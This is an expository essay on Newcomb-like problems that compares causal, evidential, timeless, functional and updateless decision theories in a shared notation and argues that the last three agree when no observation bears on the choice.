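# Newcomb-like problems on which timeless, functional and updateless decision theories agree

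## Background: five decision theories and one puzzle

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. Its two leading accounts, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), agree in everyday cases but often recommend opposite choices in a family of puzzles called Newcomb-like problems. The dispute over which account is right has lasted for decades.

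Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are newer, and most of the work on them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and the discussion site LessWrong. Under all three, an agent should choose as if she determined the output of her decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. They differ over how she should use what she has observed before choosing. On four well-known problems (Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus), all three recommend the same choice, while CDT or EDT recommends a different one.

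### Expected utility

Under all five theories, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good the agent considers it, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a traveller will earn $100 if she reaches a meeting on time and nothing if she is late. Her probability of arriving on time is 0.9 by the motorway, which has a $10 toll, and 0.6 by the coast road, which is free. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 for the motorway and 0.6 × 100 = 60 for the coast road, so she should take the motorway.

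The probability of arriving on time depends on the road she picks, and the theories differ on what "depends" means. In CDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the dependence is causal and not merely evidential. The distinction makes no difference for the traveller, because taking the motorway both causes her to arrive on time and is evidence that she will. To separate the two readings, we need a case in which an act is evidence of something good but doesn't cause it.

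### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses what are now the usual numbers. An agent stands before two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time filled the closed box beforehand. She put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box.

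| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent treats as fixed anything her act does not cause, including the contents of the closed box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning because one option is better whatever the facts are, and the choice has no causal influence on those facts. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates the point with a closed box that has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is already inside but cannot signal. The CDT agent takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000, since the predictor will usually have predicted this.

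An EDT agent chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. Learning that she had one-boxed would make her 99% confident that the closed box was full, and learning that she had two-boxed would make her 99% confident that it was empty. So she is in effect comparing the top left cell of the table with the bottom right one, and she takes only the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that two refinements of EDT, the tickle defence and ratification, yield a version that takes both boxes. The standard form, without these refinements, can be called "simple EDT".

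Evidential theorists point out that agents who follow their theory end up with more money. In Yudkowsky's retelling, causal theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational, as an eccentric might pay people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an invented rule, "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose name comes first alphabetically. A predictor who paid only followers of that rule would be rewarding a method of deciding, but Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason, and every agent is free to do that. This refutes the charge that the game is rigged in favour of one theory, but not the dominance argument, which relies on the box's contents being already settled. A causal theorist can grant that the game is fair and still want the extra $1,000.

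### One function, two places

A CDT agent disregards the match between the prediction and her act because no causal path runs from her act to the box. A simple EDT agent treats the match like any other correlation. Neither theory takes into account why the prediction and the act match, whereas the three newer theories start from that explanation.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. Yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other also shows 7336, because both depend on the same arithmetic. Similarly, an agent's reasoning computes a mathematical function from inputs to acts, her *decision function*, and a predictor with a good model of her computes that function too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this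 relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, whether or not either system causally affects the other. If the predictor's model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still present, as it is between calculators that sometimes err.

An FDT agent facing the boxes therefore imagines her decision function having a different output, along with changes to everything that depends on that output. If the function returns "one-box", it very probably returns "one-box" in the predictor's model too, and the closed box is 99% likely to be full. If it returns "two-box", the closed box is 99% likely to be empty. She takes only the closed box, as the simple EDT agent does, but for a different reason.

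The grounds for a correlation matter because many correlations involve no shared function. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a different colour for the Paris one would not have changed the Tokyo one. Levinstein and Soares's preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a more telling case, in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, since the prediction would have been the same whatever her decision function returned. So a predictor's track record does not by itself make one-boxing the right answer for her; she needs to know, or at least assume, that the record comes from tracking people's decisions. The new notion does include ordinary causal dependence. A scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the sum had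 come out differently.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a theory needs a relation of this kind because the common causes in an ordinary causal diagram don't account for every correlation. His example again uses calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an observer knows the complete starting state of each machine but has not done the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal diagrams, two events are uncorrelated for someone who knows all their causes and none of their effects. But if the observer learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, she at once becomes confident that the Venus display shows the same number, because both depend on the product she was uncertain about. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs an extra node for the unknown result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.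 TDT places the agent's decision at a node of this sort.

A function has only one output for a given input, so supposing that it returned something else means supposing a logical falsehood. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) compares this to asking how the world would look if the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3} were a different one. FDT has no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this its main drawback relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical. In the standard puzzles, the story generally makes clear who is modelling whom, so one can work out FDT's verdict without the missing account. FDT's verdict is unsettled when the story doesn't make this clear.

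### How the three theories arose

UDT was stated publicly before TDT, although TDT was named first. In August 2009, Yudkowsky's TDT was known on LessWrong mainly through allusions to it. Wei Dai, a contributor to the site, had little hope that it would be published soon and described an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines the agent as a program that has access to its own source code and receives a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input. The physical world is a larger program that runs the agent as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. The agent considers what would happen throughout the larger program if its own code returned one output or another on that input. It does not first update its probabilities on what it has seen, which is why the theory was later named "updateless".

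Yudkowsky posted his outline six days later. He summarized TDT in one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He left several problems open and said that Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of them. The full paper followed in 2010. In February of that year, Dai amended his own theory so that the agent compares whole policies instead of single outputs. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might receive. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists the amended version as UDT1.1.

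FDT came seven years later, as an attempt to present the common core of these ideas to academic philosophers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's TDT, which MIRI said "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". MIRI also explained that "UDT" had come to cover several distinct proposals, and that FDT was meant to cover much of what they share, with fewer philosophical commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares's longer treatment came out in October 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published the final version of the Damascus paper (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

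TDT and FDT both borrow the machinery of CDT but move the point of intervention from the physical act to the computation behind it. Dai, who originated UDT, wanted something closer in spirit to EDT, in which the agent conditions on her code having a certain output, as she would on any other fact she is unsure of. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a contributor to the FDT paper recalls this as a reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Although FDT is meant to generalise UDT, this disagreement is a reason to derive UDT's verdicts from UDT's own rule rather than from FDT's.

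Yudkowsky's 2010 paper argues for one-boxing, for cooperation in certain one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and for the causal answer in a chewing-gum version of the smoking lesion. The two FDT papers together cover all four problems. Dai's post works through different ones: a coin-toss game with a predictor, a series of draws from an urn, and a case in which the agent cares about all mathematical structures.

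### Newcomb-like problems and discriminating problems

Yudkowsky uses "Newcomblike" for variants of Newcomb's problem, and other writers use the word more broadly or more narrowly. In all four problems, something that matters to the agent is correlated with her act but not caused by it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT, EDT and FDT agree when such correlations arise only through the act's effects, as in the example of the traveller on the motorway. In a Newcomb-like problem the theories may disagree, and how they disagree depends on the source of the correlation. The source may be a shared function, as with a predictor or a twin who reasons exactly as the agent does, or a common cause that computes nothing, such as a lesion that gives people both a taste for smoking and cancer.

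A problem *discriminates* between two theories when they recommend different acts in it. Newcomb's problem discriminates between CDT and both simple EDT and FDT, which recommend taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, CDT and FDT agents smoke, and the simple EDT agent abstains. It takes both problems to show that FDT differs from both older theories, because an agent who one-boxes and smokes is following neither CDT nor simple EDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, on the ground that the two problems have the same structure. Nozick had already challenged one-boxers to name a difference between his puzzle and cases of the lesion type. The newer theories' candidate is subjunctive dependence, since the predictor works out what the agent will decide and the lesion does not.

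A problem can distinguish between decision theories without showing which answer is correct. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that many people in the LessWrong community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is rational even when the boxes are transparent and nearly all one-boxers leave richer. Agreement among TDT, FDT and UDT would not persuade either critic, because theories that share a starting point can share a mistake.

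A TDT agent updates her probabilities on what she has observed before she compares her options. An FDT agent considers different outputs for the observation she has received but does not treat that observation as settled. A UDT agent ranks outputs, or whole policies in the later version, from the standpoint she had before observing anything. Some problems do separate these procedures. Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus distinguish the three theories from their rivals but not from one another, and this agreement needs explaining.

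## The three decision rules in one notation

All five theories tell the agent to maximise an expected utility, so their formulas share most of their symbols, and the disagreement sits in a small part of each one. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a template that fits EDT, CDT and FDT alike:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

EU(a) is the expected utility of act *a*, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that it would come about if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The hooked arrow stands for "if she did this, that would result", and it is the only symbol whose meaning differs between the theories. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a sum of this form, and his theorem leaves the meaning of the arrow open. In 2010 Yudkowsky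 made a similar point about EDT and CDT, saying that both sides value the outcomes alike and that their dispute is "purely over probability assignments".

In the formulas, V is the utility of the outcome the agent gets, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V given what follows the bar. OBS is her observation and ACT is her physical act, and *x* and *a* are particular values of OBS and ACT respectively. "Argmax over a" means "the act *a* for which the following quantity is largest".

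### EDT and CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write evidential decision theory as

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the agent's probability distribution. Under the formula, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility, given that she has observed *x* and does *a*. The bar stands for ordinary conditioning: she discards every possibility in which she does not observe *x* or does not do *a*, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and uses them to take the average of V. If she gives *a* a probability of zero, nothing is left to rescale, and the rule leaves out that act. An EDT agent who is certain beforehand that she will do *a* will therefore do *a*, whatever else she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this awkward result to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

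For causal decision theory they write

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

In this formula, G is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and *do* is an operator that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out do(ACT = a), the agent sets ACT to *a* and cuts every arrow into it, so that the act is no longer evidence about its causes. She then follows the arrows out of ACT and recalculates each variable she reaches. Every other variable keeps the probability it had. In words, the agent chooses the act *a* that would have the highest expected utility, given what she has observed, if *a* were put in place from outside and only its effects changed.

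An example from the same paper shows how much conditioning and intervening can differ. An agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who learns that she took the $1 will suspect that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But intervening to make her take the $1 instead of the $100 would make her poorer.

Suppose an onlooker believes that the buyer is nearby with probability 0.01, that the agent always takes the $1 bill when he is, and that she takes it by mistake 1% of the time when he isn't. The probability that she takes the $1 bill is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Conditioning on her taking it raises the probability that the buyer is nearby to 0.01 ÷ 0.0199, or about 0.503, so the $1 bill is worth about 0.503 × 1,000 + 0.497 × 1 = $503. Intervening cuts the arrow from the buyer to the act, so the probability that he is nearby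 stays at 0.01 and the $1 bill is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = $10.99. The $100 bill is worth $100 either way, so it ranks below the $1 bill under conditioning and above it under intervention.

This doesn't mean an EDT agent would leave $100 on the ground. Her probabilities differ from the onlooker's, and her formula also includes OBS = x. If she has looked around and seen no buyer, she conditions on that too and values the $1 bill at $1. If EDT goes wrong, it does so only when the act is evidence of something the agent's observations haven't already revealed.

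Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's graphs for convenience. They rely only on the facts about independence that a graph records, such as that the act does not influence the prediction in Newcomb's problem. They note that any version of CDT that respects those facts gives the same verdicts.

### TDT: a different output, with the observation kept

Let F be the agent's decision function, and let F(x) be its output when the input is *x*. The three newer theories put F(x), or F as a whole, where the older theories put ACT. A causal graph shows what the agent's act brings about. The newer theories need a *dependence map*, which adds arrows from F(x) to everything that depends on that output: the agent's own act, a twin's act, or a forecast by someone who has modelled her reasoning. The do-operator works on this map as before, except that it sets F(x) or F instead of ACT.

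A map can also represent uncertainty about which computation the predictor runs. Yudkowsky does this by adding what he calls a gating variable. If the predictor runs the agent's own computation, the forecast changes with F(x), and if it runs an unrelated one, the forecast doesn't change. The expected utility of each output is then an average over the two cases.

Timeless decision theory is the hardest of the theories to quote exactly. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper prints formulas for EDT and CDT but describes the timeless procedure in words: the agent evaluates expected utility conditional on each output that her own computation might return, and returns the best one. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to "ratifiability", Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an act should still look best to an agent who has decided on it. The formula in general use is therefore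 a reconstruction, which Daniel Hintze gave in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). Hintze writes the supposition with an arrow. With the do-operator in its place, which suits Yudkowsky's account of TDT as an extension of causal networks, the rule is

TDT: argmax over a of E(V | do(F(x) = a), OBS = x)

In words, the rule is to choose the output *a* for which expected utility would be highest if the agent's decision function returned *a* on input *x*, given that the agent has observed *x*. The formula differs from CDT's only in that F(x) replaces ACT.

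The agent first supposes the output and follows its consequences through the map, then discards the cases in which she doesn't observe *x*. The order of these steps can matter only if her observation depends on F(x), as when a predictor has arranged what she sees. Some outputs may then make *x* very improbable, and the second step removes that fact from the comparison.

### FDT: the observation picks the node

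Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares print it, is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The same expression has a different meaning on each side. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. On the right, where the paper underlines the letters inside the brackets, it names a variable in her model of the world that represents the output of her own procedure. If we write F(x) for that variable, the rule is to choose the output *a* that maximizes E(V | do(F(x) = a)), the expected utility if her decision function returned *a* on input x.

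The formula no longer conditions on OBS = x, but *x* still appears in the name of the variable. Suppose that a lamp shows red or green before the agent chooses. Her map has separate variables for her output on red, F(red), and her output on green, F(green). She varies F(red) if she sees red and F(green) if she sees green. Either way, she keeps the possibilities in which the lamp shows the other colour. If a predictor has worked out how she would respond to red and acts on that forecast even when the lamp shows green, varying F(red) also changes what happens when the lamp shows green. She includes those changes in her average at their full prior weight, whereas a TDT agent who had seen red would leave them out.

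Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator called *true*, which would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the sentence held. For instance, it could give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it is unclear how to define such an operator, so they instead ask for the dependence map as an input, just as CDT asks for a causal graph, and reuse Pearl's do-operator. They acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect, because Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has given a comparable method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

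Some defenders of FDT hold that it need not be updateless, and the paper gives them some room. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe in general terms how an agent follows EDT, CDT or FDT, they allow her world-model to be a probability distribution that she has already updated on her observations. If P in the FDT formula is a distribution of that kind, the agent has conditioned on *x* before she begins. Their informal definition also has her hold fixed whatever does not depend on her function's output, and it doesn't mention a return to her prior. They are explicit about the formula, however: CDT responds to an observation by conditioning on it, and "FDT responds to observation by changing which node it intervenes upon". That makes the updateless reading the published one. The alternative can be called the *updateful reading* of FDT:

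Updateful FDT: argmax over a of E(V | do(F(x) = a), OBS = x)

This is the reconstructed TDT formula under another name. Anyone who defends FDT on this reading gives up the main improvement that MIRI claimed for it over TDT.

### Modelling an output that the agent does not yet know

Both rules require the agent to have a model that mentions the output of the calculation she is carrying out. The apparent circularity is harmless because she can name a quantity without knowing its value, just as anyone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. To name her own output, she needs an accurate description of her own procedure, and a theorem proved by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938 shows how to construct one. Programmers call the technique quining. The program consists of a template with a gap and a quoted copy of that template, and filling the gap with the quoted copy reproduces the whole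 program. The agent can therefore refer to "the output of this procedure on input *x*" before she has finished running the procedure.

The agent still has to suppose outputs other than the one her procedure will return, and each such supposition is logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this for TDT and argues that it does no harm as long as the agent does not yet know which suppositions are impossible. Even if she can guess her decision, she does not know it as a logical fact while she admits any chance that further thought could change it. In his view, the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem is worse off, because she supposes that she takes one box while a perfect simulation of her takes two, and she could tell that this is impossible before deciding anything.

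Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid the impossible suppositions, but it requires another of the same kind. The agent would ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if her actual function had a different output. She would compare a list of alternative functions and imitate the best. But Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her act, she must imagine that the predictor treated her actual function as if it behaved like the alternative.

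No experiment can show which kind of supposition is right. When an agent acts, the result matches what her theory predicted for that act, and the theories disagree about the acts she did not perform. Yudkowsky nonetheless sees an advantage for TDT. If a timeless agent tries another option "just once for curiosity", she gets the result she predicted for it, while a causal agent who tries taking one box finds a million dollars she did not expect. He also imagines a causal theorist replying that the proper test is to let an outside force unknown to the predictor press the button. Neither test is neutral, because each matches the formula of the side that proposes it. An agent who tries something out of curiosity is still deciding, so a good predictor will foresee it, and the link between function and forecast stays intact. The outside force breaks that link, as do(ACT = a) does.

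### UDT1 and UDT1.1

The notation of updateless decision theory looks quite different. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's agent cares about a list of programs, any of which might turn out to describe the physical world, and has a utility function over the ways in which they might run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the first version, UDT1, out in full:

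EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

X is the input the agent has received, and Y is an output she might return. E is a complete record of how all the programs on her list run, and the sum covers every such record. M, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that the programs would run as in E if her algorithm returned Y on input X. She returns the Y with the highest total.

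M does the job that the dependence map does in FDT, and it is just as unfinished. McAllister points out that the workings of M are not part of the formalism, and Dai called its treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. With Dai's preferred conditioning in place of an intervention, the rule in the shared notation is

UDT1: argmax over a of E(V | F(x) = a)

In words, UDT1's rule is to choose the output *a* with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, given that the agent's decision function returns *a* on input *x*. The formula differs from the published one for FDT only in lacking the *do*-operator. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT with this form, which some functional decision theorists hope to make precise. Nobody has yet formally defined probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence, and F(x) = a is false for every output except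 the one the agent returns. The *do*-operator avoids this problem but requires someone to supply the map. When M and the map assign the same probabilities to what follows from each output, UDT1 and published FDT rank the options identically.

An agent who judges from the prior still takes the evidence into account. Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards her for accuracy. Suppose that the first ball was red. Under UDT1, she chooses the number *p* that her function should return on the input "red" by averaging her score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. In half of those orders the first ball is white, so she never receives the input "red" and *p* does not affect her score. In the other half, four of the nine remaining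 balls are red, and she does best by maximising 4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9. An agent who updated on the red ball would give the same answer, because updating removes only the orders in which *p* has no effect.

UDT1.1 has the agent compare policies rather than single outputs. McAllister writes *f* for a policy, and the quantity to maximise is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the policy π that maximises E(V | F = π), which no longer conditions on the input X. She can therefore find the best policy before she observes anything. When she receives an input x, she does π(x), the action the policy prescribes for it.

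Dai originally thought this change unnecessary because he assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy. He then found an apparent counterexample, according to an earlier explanation he quotes in a comment under Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024). In a simple case from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and asks her to choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her only if the two choices match.

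Suppose a UDT1 agent sees heads and treats F(heads) and F(tails) as separate unknowns. Let *q* be her probability that she would choose $20 on tails. If she chooses $20 on heads, she is paid only when her choice on tails matches, so her expected payment is 20*q*. If she chooses $10, it is 10(1 − *q*). Choosing $10 therefore has the higher expected payment when *q* is below one third, and an agent who starts with such a prior will take the $10. This threshold follows from UDT1's rule, but LessWrong states only that the outcome depends on the agent's prior. A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies. Choosing $20 on both sides pays $20, choosing $10 on both pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing, so she always gets $20.

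The published formula for FDT has the same weakness, since do(F(heads) = $20) leaves F(tails) unchanged. TDT has it too, because conditioning on heads does not change the comparison between 20q and 10(1 − q). Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that they prefer a formalisation in which the agent compares policies, and that this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas but not in the problems their paper covers. In this version of FDT, the agent finds the policy π that maximises E(V | do(F = π)) and then does π(x).

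### Three settings

Apart from the choice between conditioning and intervening, the formulas differ in whether the agent supposes a different physical act or a different output of her function, whether she conditions on her observation, and whether she compares acts or policies.

| Theory | What the agent supposes different | How she supposes it | Conditions on the observation? | Compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
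| EDT | Her physical act | Conditioning | Yes | Acts |
| CDT | Her physical act | Intervention | Yes | Acts |
| TDT (Hintze's reconstruction) | Her function's output at *x* | Intervention | Yes | Acts |
| FDT, updateful reading | Her function's output at *x* | Intervention | Yes | Acts |
| FDT as published | Her function's output at *x* | Intervention | No | Acts |
| FDT, policy version | Her whole function | Intervention | No | Policies |
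| UDT1 | Her function's output at *x* | Conditioning | No | Acts |
| UDT1.1 | Her whole function | Conditioning | No | Policies |

The six rows for the newer theories contain only three combinations of settings. TDT shares its settings with updateful FDT, UDT1 with published FDT, and UDT1.1 with the policy version of FDT. Whether two theories with the same settings give the same verdicts depends on the column for how the agent makes her supposition. If conditioning on F(x) = a and intervening on F(x) lead her to different probabilities for the closed box, or for her twin's choice, then UDT and FDT can disagree even when she has observed nothing. In the standard puzzles, writers on both sides take the story to fix those probabilities. TDT, FDT and UDT can then differ only in how they treat the observation and whether they choose acts or policies, and neither difference has any effect in a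 problem where the agent learns nothing that bears on her choice.

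## Why the rules coincide when no observation matters

If an observation has no bearing on a choice, conditioning on it should not change the choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, come closest to a published statement of this for the newer theories. They compare FDT with an "updateful" version, which conditions on the observation, and find that both take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a twin who reasons the same way. The two versions disagree when the agent can see inside both boxes before choosing. According to MacDermott and colleagues, not conditioning on the observation can matter only when the agent chooses a conditional policy, which may prescribe different acts for different observations.

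They do not discuss TDT, and they know of no earlier updateful version of FDT, although theirs has the same settings as Hintze's reconstruction of TDT. They also give no proof, but one follows in a few lines from the theories' formulas. This derivation is not a published theorem, and it is mainly useful for showing what the agreement depends on.

### A single possible observation

Suppose the agent can receive only one input, x₀. In Newcomb's problem, x₀ is the sight of an open box and a closed one, which is the same whatever the predictor has done.

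The TDT formula conditions on OBS = x₀. But x₀ is the only input the agent could receive, so P(OBS = x₀) is 1, and conditioning leaves every probability as it was. Therefore

E(V | do(F(x₀) = a), OBS = x₀) = E(V | do(F(x₀) = a))

A TDT agent maximises the left side, and an agent following the published version of FDT maximises the right side. The two sides are equal only if x₀ has probability 1 under every output the agent considers, including those she will not choose. If supposing that she takes both boxes made x₀ less likely, conditioning on x₀ would hide one of the consequences of taking both boxes.

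The difference between acts and policies disappears as well. A policy assigns one of *k* acts to each of *n* possible observations, so there are *k*ⁿ policies. Two acts and two observations give four policies, but two acts and one observation give only two. If x₀ is the only input, "do *a* at x₀" describes the agent's whole decision function, so do(F = π) and do(F(x₀) = a) are the same supposition. Likewise, in McAllister's notation for UDT, when the set of inputs has a single member, each mapping from inputs to outputs corresponds to exactly one output, so UDT1.1 ranks the same options as UDT1.

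UDT conditions on the output instead of intervening on it, but that makes no difference as long as its "mathematical intuition" matches the dependence map. Every version of the three theories then reduces to one rule:

argmax over a of E(V | do(F = a))

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar shorthand, leaving *x* out of their formulas when the agent observes nothing. In the Oxford master's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett drops the observation from FDT's formula altogether, considering it an unnecessary complication for assessing the theory.

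### What the proof takes for granted

The proof compares agents who have the same prior and utilities and differ only in their decision theory. If one agent trusted the predictor and another thought the predictor guessed at random, they might choose differently even if they used the same decision theory.

The theories must also share a dependence map. This assumption is much less secure, because none of them explains how to construct one. MacDermott and colleagues say that UDT and FDT are hard to compare when neither has a formal definition. To them, the two theories' intended notions of dependence appear to coincide, so they prefer to class UDT with FDT, even though Dai prefers conditioning. The proof requires these notions to coincide at least for the problem at hand.

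Ties also need a rule, because the formulas don't determine which of two equally good acts to choose. Agents with the same expected utilities will agree on which acts are best, but two agents who can each take one of two identical $20 notes may pick different notes without their theories differing in any interesting sense.

Finally, the problem must involve only one decision by the agent. Barnett shows what can go wrong otherwise with an example based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year she could have sent in a form to take $100 off the price, but she can't remember whether she did. Let *p* be her probability that she sent it. Joining gains her $50 if she did and loses her $50 if she didn't, so its expected value is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, and she should join only if *p* is at least one half.

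If she ranks whole plans that cover both years, the best plan is to send the form and then join, which gains $50. If she then carries out her part of that plan, she joins even when she is nearly certain that she never sent the form. Barnett avoids this result by treating policies as equivalent whenever they prescribe the same act in the present decision, reasoning that an agent who is unsure of her past act is not choosing it now. The proof for a single observation doesn't need this stipulation, because two policies with only one entry each are identical if they prescribe the same act.

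### When observations do no harm

Strictly speaking, an agent almost never has only one possible observation. In Dai's theory, the input includes all the agent's memories as well as what she sees, and nobody faces Newcomb's problem without first learning the rules. If the theories agreed only for agents who could not have observed anything else, the result would rarely apply.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, says that choosing a policy and updating before choosing an act lead to identical policies in "normal problems", but not in some Newcomb-like ones. It also describes which problems are fair to each kind of theory, meaning they reward agents only for their behaviour. In a problem fair to an updateless theory, the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any input, whereas in one fair to a theory like TDT, it may depend only on what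 she does given the inputs she actually receives.

What an agent would do on some other input can affect what she observes or what she earns after observing it. A proof that the rules coincide needs two conditions to rule out both effects.

1. The probability of each observation is the same under every policy: P(OBS = x | do(F = π)) = P(x).
2. After the agent observes *x*, her expected payoff depends on her policy only through the act it prescribes at *x*: E(V | do(F = π), OBS = x) = v(x, π(x)).

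In condition 2, v(x, a) stands for the expected payoff of doing *a* after observing *x*. When both conditions hold, averaging over the observations gives

E(V | do(F = π)) = Σ P(x) · v(x, π(x))

Each term of the sum contains only one entry of the policy, so changing the act at one observation changes only that observation's term. The best policy therefore prescribes, at each *x* with positive probability, the act with the highest v(x, a). UDT1.1 and the policy version of FDT both select this policy.

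A TDT agent who has observed *x* compares E(V | do(F(x) = a), OBS = x) for each act a. She may not know what she would have done on other inputs, but condition 2 makes that irrelevant, so she is just comparing the values of v(x, a) and chooses the same act.

An agent who follows the published version of FDT keeps the other observations in her calculation. She maximises

P(x) · v(x, a) + C

where C is the contribution of every observation other than *x*. Changing her output at *x* doesn't change C, provided that the dependence map has no arrow from F(x) to her outputs on other inputs. Multiplying every option's value by the same positive number and then adding the same constant does not alter their order, so she too chooses the act with the highest v(x, a). So does a UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition matches the map.

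Dai points out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that an agent who receives an input can ignore any program that never calls her algorithm with that input and does not depend on its output. She does not need to set such a program's probability to zero and rescale the rest. Ignoring these programs amounts to dropping the constant C, and rescaling would only divide what remains by P(x).

Dai's urn, with its five red and five white balls, satisfies both conditions if we consider only the forecast for the second draw. The first ball is red with probability one half whatever the agent would then forecast, and her score after a red ball depends only on the forecast she makes after a red ball. She therefore answers 4/9 whether or not she updates.

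The conditions also justify starting the analysis of Newcomb's problem after the agent has learned the rules. Suppose that before hearing of the predictor, the agent thought she had a one-in-a-million chance of ever being offered the boxes. The offer does not depend on the prediction, and the payoff depends only on how the agent responds to the offer. Before she hears of the predictor, a policy of one-boxing adds $990,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.99 to her expected wealth, and two-boxing adds $0.011. Once she has heard the offer, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing is 90 times as valuable in both cases. If the predictor made the offer only to people predicted to take both boxes, condition 1 would fail and the argument would not hold.

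An observation is *decision-relevant* if the best option can depend on whether the agent updates on it, or on whether she chooses acts or policies. When both conditions hold, no observation is decision-relevant, however informative it is. For example, the colour of the first ball gives the agent a good deal of information about the second, and she uses that information under every rule.

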